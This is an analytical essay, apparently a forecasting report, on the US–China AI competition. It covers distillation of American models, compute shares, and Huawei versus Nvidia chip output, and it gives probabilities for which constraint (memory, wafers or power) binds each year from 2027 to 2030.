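A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In talks in Chengdu that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, also reports that a US official called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

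There is little doubt that it happens. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese labs had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. The harder question is how much such data is worth. Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. The results for R1 show what carries over:

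| Model | Active parameters (billions) | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled into Qwen-32B | 32 | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen-7B | 7 | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small models kept most of the teacher's skill at mathematics but lost much of its skill at science. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a lab needs severalfold for a broad range of skills, and by far more for narrow ones. If the reduction is threefold, a tenfold gap in computing power shrinks to 3.3-fold, and the formula gives a lag of about six months. That is close to the lag Epoch and CAISI measure, but the match could be luck, because the reduction and the growth rate are both rough guesses.

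Two researchers think the benefit of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is overstated. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that it mostly helps to start post-training in a new subject, and that a long process of reinforcement learning follows, which a lab can't copy from those outputs. Distillation has come to matter less as reinforcement learning has grown. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, also doubts that losing access to American models would slow Chinese labs much.

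Lambert disagrees with the agencies' advisory about Fable 5's role in Kimi K3. The advisory lists Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled for its Kimi K2 and K3 models. Lambert says Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, and the dates support this. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot could have collected some of its answers but couldn't have built much of K3 on them.

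How much the United States could gain by stopping distillation depends on how much computing power it saves Chinese labs. If distillation cuts the computing power they need by a factor of three, ending it would add about six months to their lag, compared with about two months for a factor of 1.5. Anthropic hopes that tighter controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. On the same assumptions, and with no distillation, a 12-month lead would require a tenfold gap in computing power, which seems within reach, and a 24-month lead would require a hundredfold gap. Epoch expects Nvidia's output in 2028 to be about a hundred times what Huawei can make with Chinese memory, but for the gap in total computing power to be that large, China would also have to lose nearly all its foreign chips.

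### If China pooled its chips

National totals matter less if one country divides its chips among many companies and the other puts them in one project. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, and in 2025 it expected those shares to hold through 2027. OpenAI, however, had 5% to 10% of the world total and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China starts to combine its chips in 2026, and a single national project ends up with 10% of the world total. American chips stay divided among companies, the largest of which has 15% to 20%. That company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as the Chinese project, although the United States as a whole has five times as much as China.

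China's share now looks smaller than that, and the leading American company's share looks larger. Google's own TPUs alone made up about a fifth of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. The table applies the same two-thirds pooling to three current estimates of China's share:

| China's share of world AI computing power | Pooled share | Leading US company | Ratio | Lag at tenfold yearly growth |
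| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% (AI Futures Project, for 2027) | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 | 2–4 months |
| 14% (ChinaTalk, including rented chips) | 9% | 20% | 2.1 | 4 months |
| 9% (ChinaTalk, chips in China) | 6% | 20% | 3.3 | 6 months |
| 5% (Epoch AI, chips that Chinese companies own) | 3.3% | 20% | 6 | 9 months |

The 14% figure is the least useful here because Beijing can't commandeer rented chips. China's share is also probably falling. By the end of 2026, China should have about 3.6 million H100e at home, at most 8% of the world total. The 20% figure overstates what Google can devote to one model, since Google rents out some of its TPUs and uses others to run its products.

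Pooling computing power would still help China a lot. A lab with 1% of the world's computing power has between a tenth and a fifth of what AI Futures Project estimates OpenAI had, so a merged project would probably cut the lag by several months. But there is little sign of a merger. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 large language models in the Chinese market, and their developers are in a fierce price war. Pooling would also take chips away from the widespread use of AI that Beijing wants. Rhodium Group reports an official target of 90% penetration across the economy by 2029. And if Washington saw a national project forming, it could merge American efforts too.

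### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's argument that a lead in chips reinforces itself depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress in American labs, from a threefold yearly gain to a ninefold one, and none of the gains leaked. The gap in effective computing power would then widen threefold every year, even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

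Scarce chips would limit this speed-up, as they do in AI Futures Project's model. This makes the feedback weaker than it sounds, but it also gives most of the benefit to the country with more chips.

So far, the gap shows little sign of the feedback. Epoch wrote in April that the gains to AI companies from using their own models were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Scaling01 finds that Anthropic's models have been improving by 25 points a year on Epoch's index, against about 14 for both OpenAI's and Moonshot's. Anthropic's faster pace might be an early sign of the feedback, but OpenAI has far more chips than Moonshot, so its models should also be improving faster than Moonshot's. Anthropic's figure also depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, and falls to 18 points without it. The gap in hacking skills, as measured by UK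 AISI, has narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

Chinese labs also get some of the same help. Kimi K3 is level with Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level code that determines how efficiently a chip runs, and faster kernels let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. Chinese researchers can also use American models for research, unless the companies manage to keep them out. The strongest form of the feedback therefore depends on American labs keeping their best models to themselves, which they already do for months at a time.

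Chip design could become part of the same loop. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten semiconductor research and development. Nvidia can send a better design to TSMC, which has the processes to make it, but Huawei would gain less while it lacks memory to put beside the logic dies. Software can do little to shorten the months a factory needs to test each change, so I expect AI to widen the lead in design sooner than it helps China close the gap in manufacturing.

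### Military use

Many military uses of AI need few chips. A drone that recognises targets has to run its model on board, with little power and perhaps no connection to a data center. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 7 gigabytes, about as much memory as a phone has, and vision models for drones can be much smaller. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. A shortage of data center chips will hardly affect the smaller systems, and distillation works especially well for making them because they need only a narrow set of skills.

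Large cyber campaigns need much more. An attacker who wants to search thousands of programs for flaws and then break into many networks at once needs a strong model and enough chips to run many copies for days, so both the lag in quality and the ratio in quantity matter. But an army doesn't need most of a country's chips. In Huawei's CloudMatrix test, 256 chips held about 15,000 conversations at once with DeepSeek-R1. At that rate, one percent of China's computing power, including rented chips, could hold about 2 million conversations. The real number might be a tenth of that or less, because newer models are several times larger and agents build up long records that fill the memory. Even 100,000 hacking agents would be a serious force, and the government could take the chips from commercial users.

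The United States could run many more copies, but it isn't clear how much the extra copies would add. If the easy flaws run out, a better model may find new flaws that more copies of an old model can't. If the work is mostly trying known methods on a vast number of targets, the number of copies matters more than the quality of the model.

A lead of a few months is most clearly valuable in cyber defence. With Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Rhodium expects China to have a model with similar hacking abilities within months, but that model won't be able to exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed. This benefit requires only that defenders get the stronger model first and that users install the patches, so the US doesn't need to run a large number of agents to gain it.

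## Forecasts for 2027 to 2030 and the constraint that binds each year

Most forecasts of the lead are ratios, such as Nvidia making 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. To turn a ratio into a date, we also need growth rates:

time to parity = ln R ÷ ln g

R is Nvidia's output today divided by Huawei's, and g is Huawei's yearly growth factor divided by Nvidia's. If R is 25 and g is 2, Huawei would reach parity in about 4.6 years.

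A g of 2 would be extraordinary, though, because Huawei would have to more than quadruple its output every year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to slightly more than double each year, from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the gap would fall from 200 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028. That makes g about 1.4, and at that rate parity would come 13 years after 2028. If g stays below 1, as in McGuire's figures for 2025 to 2027, Huawei never catches up.

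The lag formula already used for AI capability also works for output, with G as the leader's own yearly growth factor:

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln G

With R at 25 and G at 2.1, Huawei is about 4.3 years behind in output. If Nvidia's growth slowed to 40% a year, the same 25-fold gap would be a lag of almost 10 years, even though catching up would be easier. A lag in years is therefore a poor guide to when the lead will end.

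Even in Epoch's very optimistic case for Chinese memory, where Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, Huawei's output only roughly doubles each year. If Nvidia's output also kept doubling, Nvidia would still make 24 to 36 times as much as Huawei in 2030. Huawei would narrow that ratio only if Nvidia's growth slowed.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at 812,000, close to Epoch's figure of 800,000. The table's 2026 outcomes are Epoch's estimates because the year isn't over.

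| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei chips in 2025, attributed to US officials | 200,000 | 812,000 | 4 times too low |
| Huawei chips in 2025, SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 812,000 | 1% too low |
| Huawei chips in 2026, SemiAnalysis | 250,000–300,000 | 1.5 million | 5–6 times too low |
| Huawei chips in 2026, McGuire's likelier case | 1 million | 1.5 million | A third too low |
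| Huawei chips in 2026, McGuire's high case | 2 million | 1.5 million | A third too high |
| Chinese HBM stacks in 2026, SemiAnalysis | 2 million | 1.2 million | Two thirds too high |

The 200,000 figure may have been a fair estimate of what China could make with its own parts. Huawei made many more because it had stockpiled logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. SemiAnalysis, which knew about both stockpiles, called the figure "significantly off the mark". Its own forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, although it had the advantage of forecasting in September.

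Its forecast for 2026 failed for a different reason. It was close on the number of chips that Chinese HBM could support, but Huawei put slower memory in half of its chips and made its foreign stockpile last longer. The miss is smaller in computing power than in number of chips, because many of the extra chips are weak. The forecast implied at most 230,000 H100e, which was about 4 times too low.

In March 2026, TechInsights made a similar mistake when it doubted that SMIC's N+3 process could work for data center chips. It was right that large dies would yield badly, but Huawei made the dies smaller. Epoch says the Ascend 950 uses N+3, and the first version was already in mass production that quarter.

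Forecasters have tended to predict the shortage they were studying correctly but misjudge how well Huawei would work around it. They have also been too optimistic about some of China's inputs, including HBM and Huawei's own factories. The errors in chip counts have had little effect on forecasts of the overall gap, because most of the unexpected chips were weak and Nvidia's output was growing too. McGuire's high case put Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and Epoch's estimate is just under 4%.

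Forecasters have also been slow to identify what limits production. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* named chip manufacturing and software as China's two main bottlenecks, but Epoch's later work ranks memory as the main one. The earlier article also predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training, and so far they have.

### What forecasters expect by 2030

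Morgan Stanley has published some of the most bullish forecasts for Chinese chips. In *China's AI Accelerators* (April 2026), Chan, Yu and colleagues forecast that Chinese companies would supply 86% of the country's AI chips by 2030. They also put Chinese chips about two generations behind American ones, so they don't expect Huawei to win on chip quality. The report discloses that Morgan Stanley does business with companies it covers. It also noted falling prices, but by September Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times.

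In *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, Hart (2026) reports that China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of investment over five years. That is about 10 million H100e if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, or about 5 million if it counts 8-bit operations. Nvidia makes 10 million H100e in a little over five months at its 2026 rate. China should have about 3.6 million installed by the end of this year, so reaching 10 million would take growth of only 29% a year, much slower than in Epoch's optimistic memory case. However, governments often set targets that they expect to beat.

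Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) puts Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC today. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of 1.4 nm chips by 2031, three years after the date Fortune gives for TSMC. This would narrow the lag from about five years to three, if we accept Huawei's way of counting stacked transistors.

| Forecast or target | Year | What it covers |
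| --- | --- | --- |
| McGuire, high case | 2027 | Huawei makes 2% as much computing power as Nvidia |
| AI Futures Project | 2027 | China has 15% of the world's advanced AI chips and the United States 75% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | Huawei makes 1% as much computing power as Nvidia |
| Anthropic | 2028 | American models lead by 12–24 months with tight controls, or a few months without |
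| Epoch AI, very fast memory growth | 2030 | Huawei makes 12–18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | 2030 | Chinese firms supply 86% of China's AI chips |
| Hart, on the ministry's target | 2030 | China has 9,800 exaflops installed |
| Fortune, on Huawei's target | 2031 | Huawei makes chips with 1.4 nm-class density |

AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls as loosely as before, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to more equipment and parts. It thinks enforcement could determine whether the American lead in AI as a whole almost disappears by 2030 or lasts beyond 2035. That lead also depends partly on whether China pools its chips.

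### Why 86% self-sufficiency isn't parity

Self-sufficiency is the share of China's own purchases that Chinese companies supply:

self-sufficiency = domestic supply ÷ (domestic supply + imports)

This formula leaves out American output. China could reach 100% immediately by stopping all imports, but it would then have less computing power. Chinese companies already supply roughly 60% to 70% of the computing power China is adding in 2026, counting smuggled chips in the total, yet they produce only about a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia.

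Morgan Stanley's revisions show how misleading the percentage can be:

| Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2030 | Chinese market | Self-sufficiency | Implied sales by Chinese firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier forecast | $67 billion | 76% | $51 billion |
| April 2026 | $67 billion | 86% | $58 billion |
| Mid-2026 | $91 billion | 70% | $64 billion |

The first row comes from VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI sau 4 năm*, which gives the $51 billion figure directly and confirms that the bank measures self-sufficiency in money. The last row comes from Wallstreetcn. Forecast self-sufficiency fell from 86% to 70%, but the expected sales of Chinese firms rose. UDN's *美堵 Blackwell 漏洞反成催化劑* explains that the bank had started counting what Chinese cloud companies spend abroad and had raised its estimates for ByteDance and state buyers.

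Morgan Stanley also expects the world market for AI semiconductors to reach $753 billion in 2030. Chinese firms' $64 billion would be about 8.5% of that. Nvidia's chips currently provide several times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's, so the Chinese share of computing power would probably be lower. Under these forecasts, China could be largely self-sufficient while the United States still had a very large lead.

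TrendForce goes further than Morgan Stanley, expecting Chinese chips to take 90% of the domestic market. Nvidia still had a third of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to IDC, so the forecast looks too fast if it covers all AI chips. It is more plausible if it covers only the high-end chips that Nvidia can't legally sell.

### Memory and then wafers in China

Memory will almost certainly be China's binding constraint in 2027. Its stockpile of foreign HBM will have run out, and The Standard puts the yield of the HBM3E that CXMT is starting to make at only 20% to 30%.

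By 2028, Epoch expects the constraint to start shifting from memory to chip performance. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM accounts for about 81% of the total gap in 2026 but 52% in 2028, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

Huawei can't buy performance as an input, but it can raise it by printing denser transistors, which SMIC can barely do, or by putting more logic in each package, which takes more wafers. Nvidia can do both. Epoch expects Nvidia's Feynman chips in 2028 to stack two layers of logic, with over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, against about 137 million for an Ascend. TSMC also plans to increase the largest package it can make from 5.5 times the size of a maximum-size die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Trying to make up for weaker performance is therefore likely to leave China short of wafers.

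How soon this happens depends on SMIC. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that Morgan Stanley once expected SMIC to make at most 18,000 AI wafers a month by 2027. In the later forecast in VnEconomy, China makes 20,000 wafers a month at 12 nm and below in 2027, 42,000 in 2028 and 50,000 in 2030, with yields rising to about 50%. The forecast's starting figure of 8,000 for 2025 is so low that it may count only wafers for AI chips.

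In 2028, Huawei would need only about 9,000 wafers a month to use all the Chinese HBM that Epoch expects it to get, even at today's yields. Memory should therefore still be the limit on Huawei's output, unless other chips use far more wafers than forecasters expect.

In 2030 the binding constraint could shift to wafers. Suppose that half of Huawei's 400 mm² dies work, three quarters of the packages survive, and SMIC's N+4 process gets 20% more arithmetic from the same area. Each wafer would then provide about 16 H100e, and Huawei would need 62,000 to 93,000 wafers a month to reach the 12 to 18 million H100e in Epoch's optimistic case. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 50,000 wafers a month would provide just under 10 million H100e, shared among all Chinese designers. If memory supply grew quickly, wafers would probably run short, unless SMIC got anywhere near its reported target of 600,000 a month.

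### Memory and then power in the United States

American companies are also short of memory, and Wang and colleagues expect the worldwide shortage to get worse in 2027. But power could replace memory as the main constraint as early as 2028. The chips Nvidia makes in 2026 need about 18 gigawatts, including power for everything else at the data center. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the 48 million H100e assumed for 2027 would need about 27 gigawatts, and the 100 million assumed for 2028 about 40.

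The IEA expects the world to add about 90 gigawatts of AI data centers by the end of the decade, or roughly 22 a year. Its forecast and Epoch's can't both be right unless chip efficiency improves much faster. Epoch estimates Nvidia's output from the memory supply, so its figure doesn't show whether customers could power all the chips. But the IEA may be too cautious, since its forecast allows for shortages of both chips and power equipment. AI Futures Project doesn't expect energy to be a big obstacle for American companies in 2027 or 2028, but thinks it would matter more in the 2030s.

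Money could also run short. Morgan Stanley's forecast for AI semiconductors implies that spending will grow by about 12% a year between 2026 and 2030. On that budget, Nvidia could double its output every year only if computing power per dollar improved by almost 80% a year.

### The most likely constraint each year

The probabilities below are rough judgments based on these calculations. "Fabrication" includes the limit on chip performance caused by too few wafers or an old process.

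| Year | Country | Most likely constraint | Probability | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | China | Memory | 85% | The foreign stockpile is gone and CXMT's yields are low |
| 2027 | United States | Memory | 60% | The worldwide shortage gets worse, while companies can still find some power |
| 2028 | China | Memory | 65% | SMIC should have wafers to spare |
| 2028 | United States | Power | 45% | Nvidia's expected output needs about 40 gigawatts |
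| 2029 | China | Memory | 50% | HBM production grows, but so does the logic in each chip |
| 2029 | United States | Power | 55% | Turbines and transformers take years to arrive |
| 2030 | China | Fabrication | 50% | Fast memory growth would need more wafers than Morgan Stanley expects |
| 2030 | United States | Power | 55% | A transformer ordered today might not arrive until 2031 |

For the United States, power and memory are almost equally likely to be the binding constraint in 2028. New memory factories should ease the memory shortage after that, leaving power and money as the most likely constraints. For China, 2029 is the hardest year to forecast. If CXMT gives HBM as much capacity as Wang and colleagues expect but its yields stay low, memory could remain the constraint through 2030.

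Power is not the binding constraint for China in any year from 2027 to 2030, because the country has far more of it than its chips can use. It would become one only if China got tens of millions of chips.

Talent has perhaps a 5% chance of being the main limit in either country in any of these years. Engineers affect how fast yields improve, but hiring more of them wouldn't immediately make up for missing machines or memory. AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on computing power as on labor, which suggests that chips are the scarcer input in AI research, though higher spending on an input doesn't prove that it is scarcer.

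### Three scenarios

How much these constraints matter depends on export controls and the American electricity supply. The table compares the computing power added in the United States with all that China adds in the same year. For the United States, the first two rows include all of Nvidia's output except what goes to China, and the third includes only the chips the country has enough electricity to run.

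| Scenario | 2028 | 2030 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls stay as they are | 22–36× | 8–40× | 55% |
| Washington loosens the controls, or companies evade them widely | About 10× | 5–12× | 35% |
| American power stalls and Chinese memory grows very fast | About 1.5× | 1–2× | Under 5% |

The remaining probability covers shocks such as a blockade of Taiwan.

**If controls stay as they are**, Chinese companies would make about 2.3 million H100e in 2028, including chips with slower memory. Smugglers might add 0.5 million at the 2025 rate, or about 2 million if the same number of chips were all Rubins. The gap, which is 12 to 14 times this year, would widen because Nvidia's output would quadruple by 2028.

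By 2030, Chinese output could be 5 million H100e if growth slows to 40% a year after 2028, or as much as 10 million based on Morgan Stanley's wafer forecast. Nvidia's output might still be 100 million if money or power runs short. If its customers can keep adding 40 gigawatts a year, better efficiency would raise that to about 200 million.

**The controls loosen or leak.** If China bought 3 million H200s in 2028, smugglers diverted 4% of Nvidia's output, and Chinese production stayed the same, China would add about 9 million H100e. Beijing could still block the purchases, as it seems to have done this year. Digital Today, citing the Financial Times, reports that Washington approved H200 sales in March but that local regulatory problems kept Nvidia from shipping any at first. In *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026), Oxford Economics expects Beijing to keep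 pushing for domestic chips even if the exports go ahead.

Leaked memory would help less than leaked finished chips. In Epoch's extreme case, Huawei gets enough smuggled HBM for 11 million H100e in 2028, but making them would take about 68,000 wafers a month even if half of the dies worked. Morgan Stanley expects only 42,000 a month that year, so Huawei would run out of logic dies before it used all the memory.

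**American power stalls and Chinese memory grows quickly.** If the United States could add only 4 gigawatts of AI chips a year, it would switch on about 10 million H100e in 2028 and 20 million in 2030. China might reach 7 million in 2028 if CXMT doubled both its HBM wafers and its yield. In 2030, SMIC's output would probably limit China to about 10 million, half the American figure. If Chinese output then doubled every year while the American figure grew by 40% a year, the parity formula implies that China would catch up in 1.9 years, or about 2032. China could catch up by 2030 only if it also had far more wafers than Morgan Stanley expects.

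### Dates to watch

- **February 17, 2027.** Data centers abroad that already serve large Chinese customers need a licence by this date. Widespread approvals would make the second scenario more likely, and refusals could take about a million H100e away from China.
- **First quarter of 2027.** Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT. If it ships hundreds of thousands by the summer, it has found more fast memory than Epoch expects. A launch with few deliveries would support the memory forecast.
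- **During 2027.** CXMT's Shanghai factory should start volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT's planned factories could take it past 600,000 wafers a month in total, but what matters here is how many it uses for HBM. If its HBM3E yield also rose above 50%, fabrication could become China's main limit by 2029.
- **Third quarter of 2027.** The Ascend 960PR is due. If it uses slower memory and sells in large numbers, forecasts based on HBM alone will again be too low.
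- **Early 2028.** Nvidia will have had to settle the memory on Rubin Ultra. If each chip gets much more than the 256 gigabytes Epoch assumes, Nvidia will make fewer of them, which would delay the American power shortage.
- **Summer 2028.** The Texas grid operator forecasts a power shortfall. If data centers keep opening there on schedule, the power forecast for 2029 and 2030 is probably too pessimistic.
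- **Late 2028.** The Ascend 970 needs much more logic than the 950 and memory somewhere between HBM3E and HBM4. If it arrives on time and in volume, China has made progress on memory, wafers and packaging at once. A delay would leave the forecasts for 2030 looking too generous to China.
- **2030.** Huawei plans its first Ascend with stacked logic. Good yields would raise the estimates for the early 2030s.
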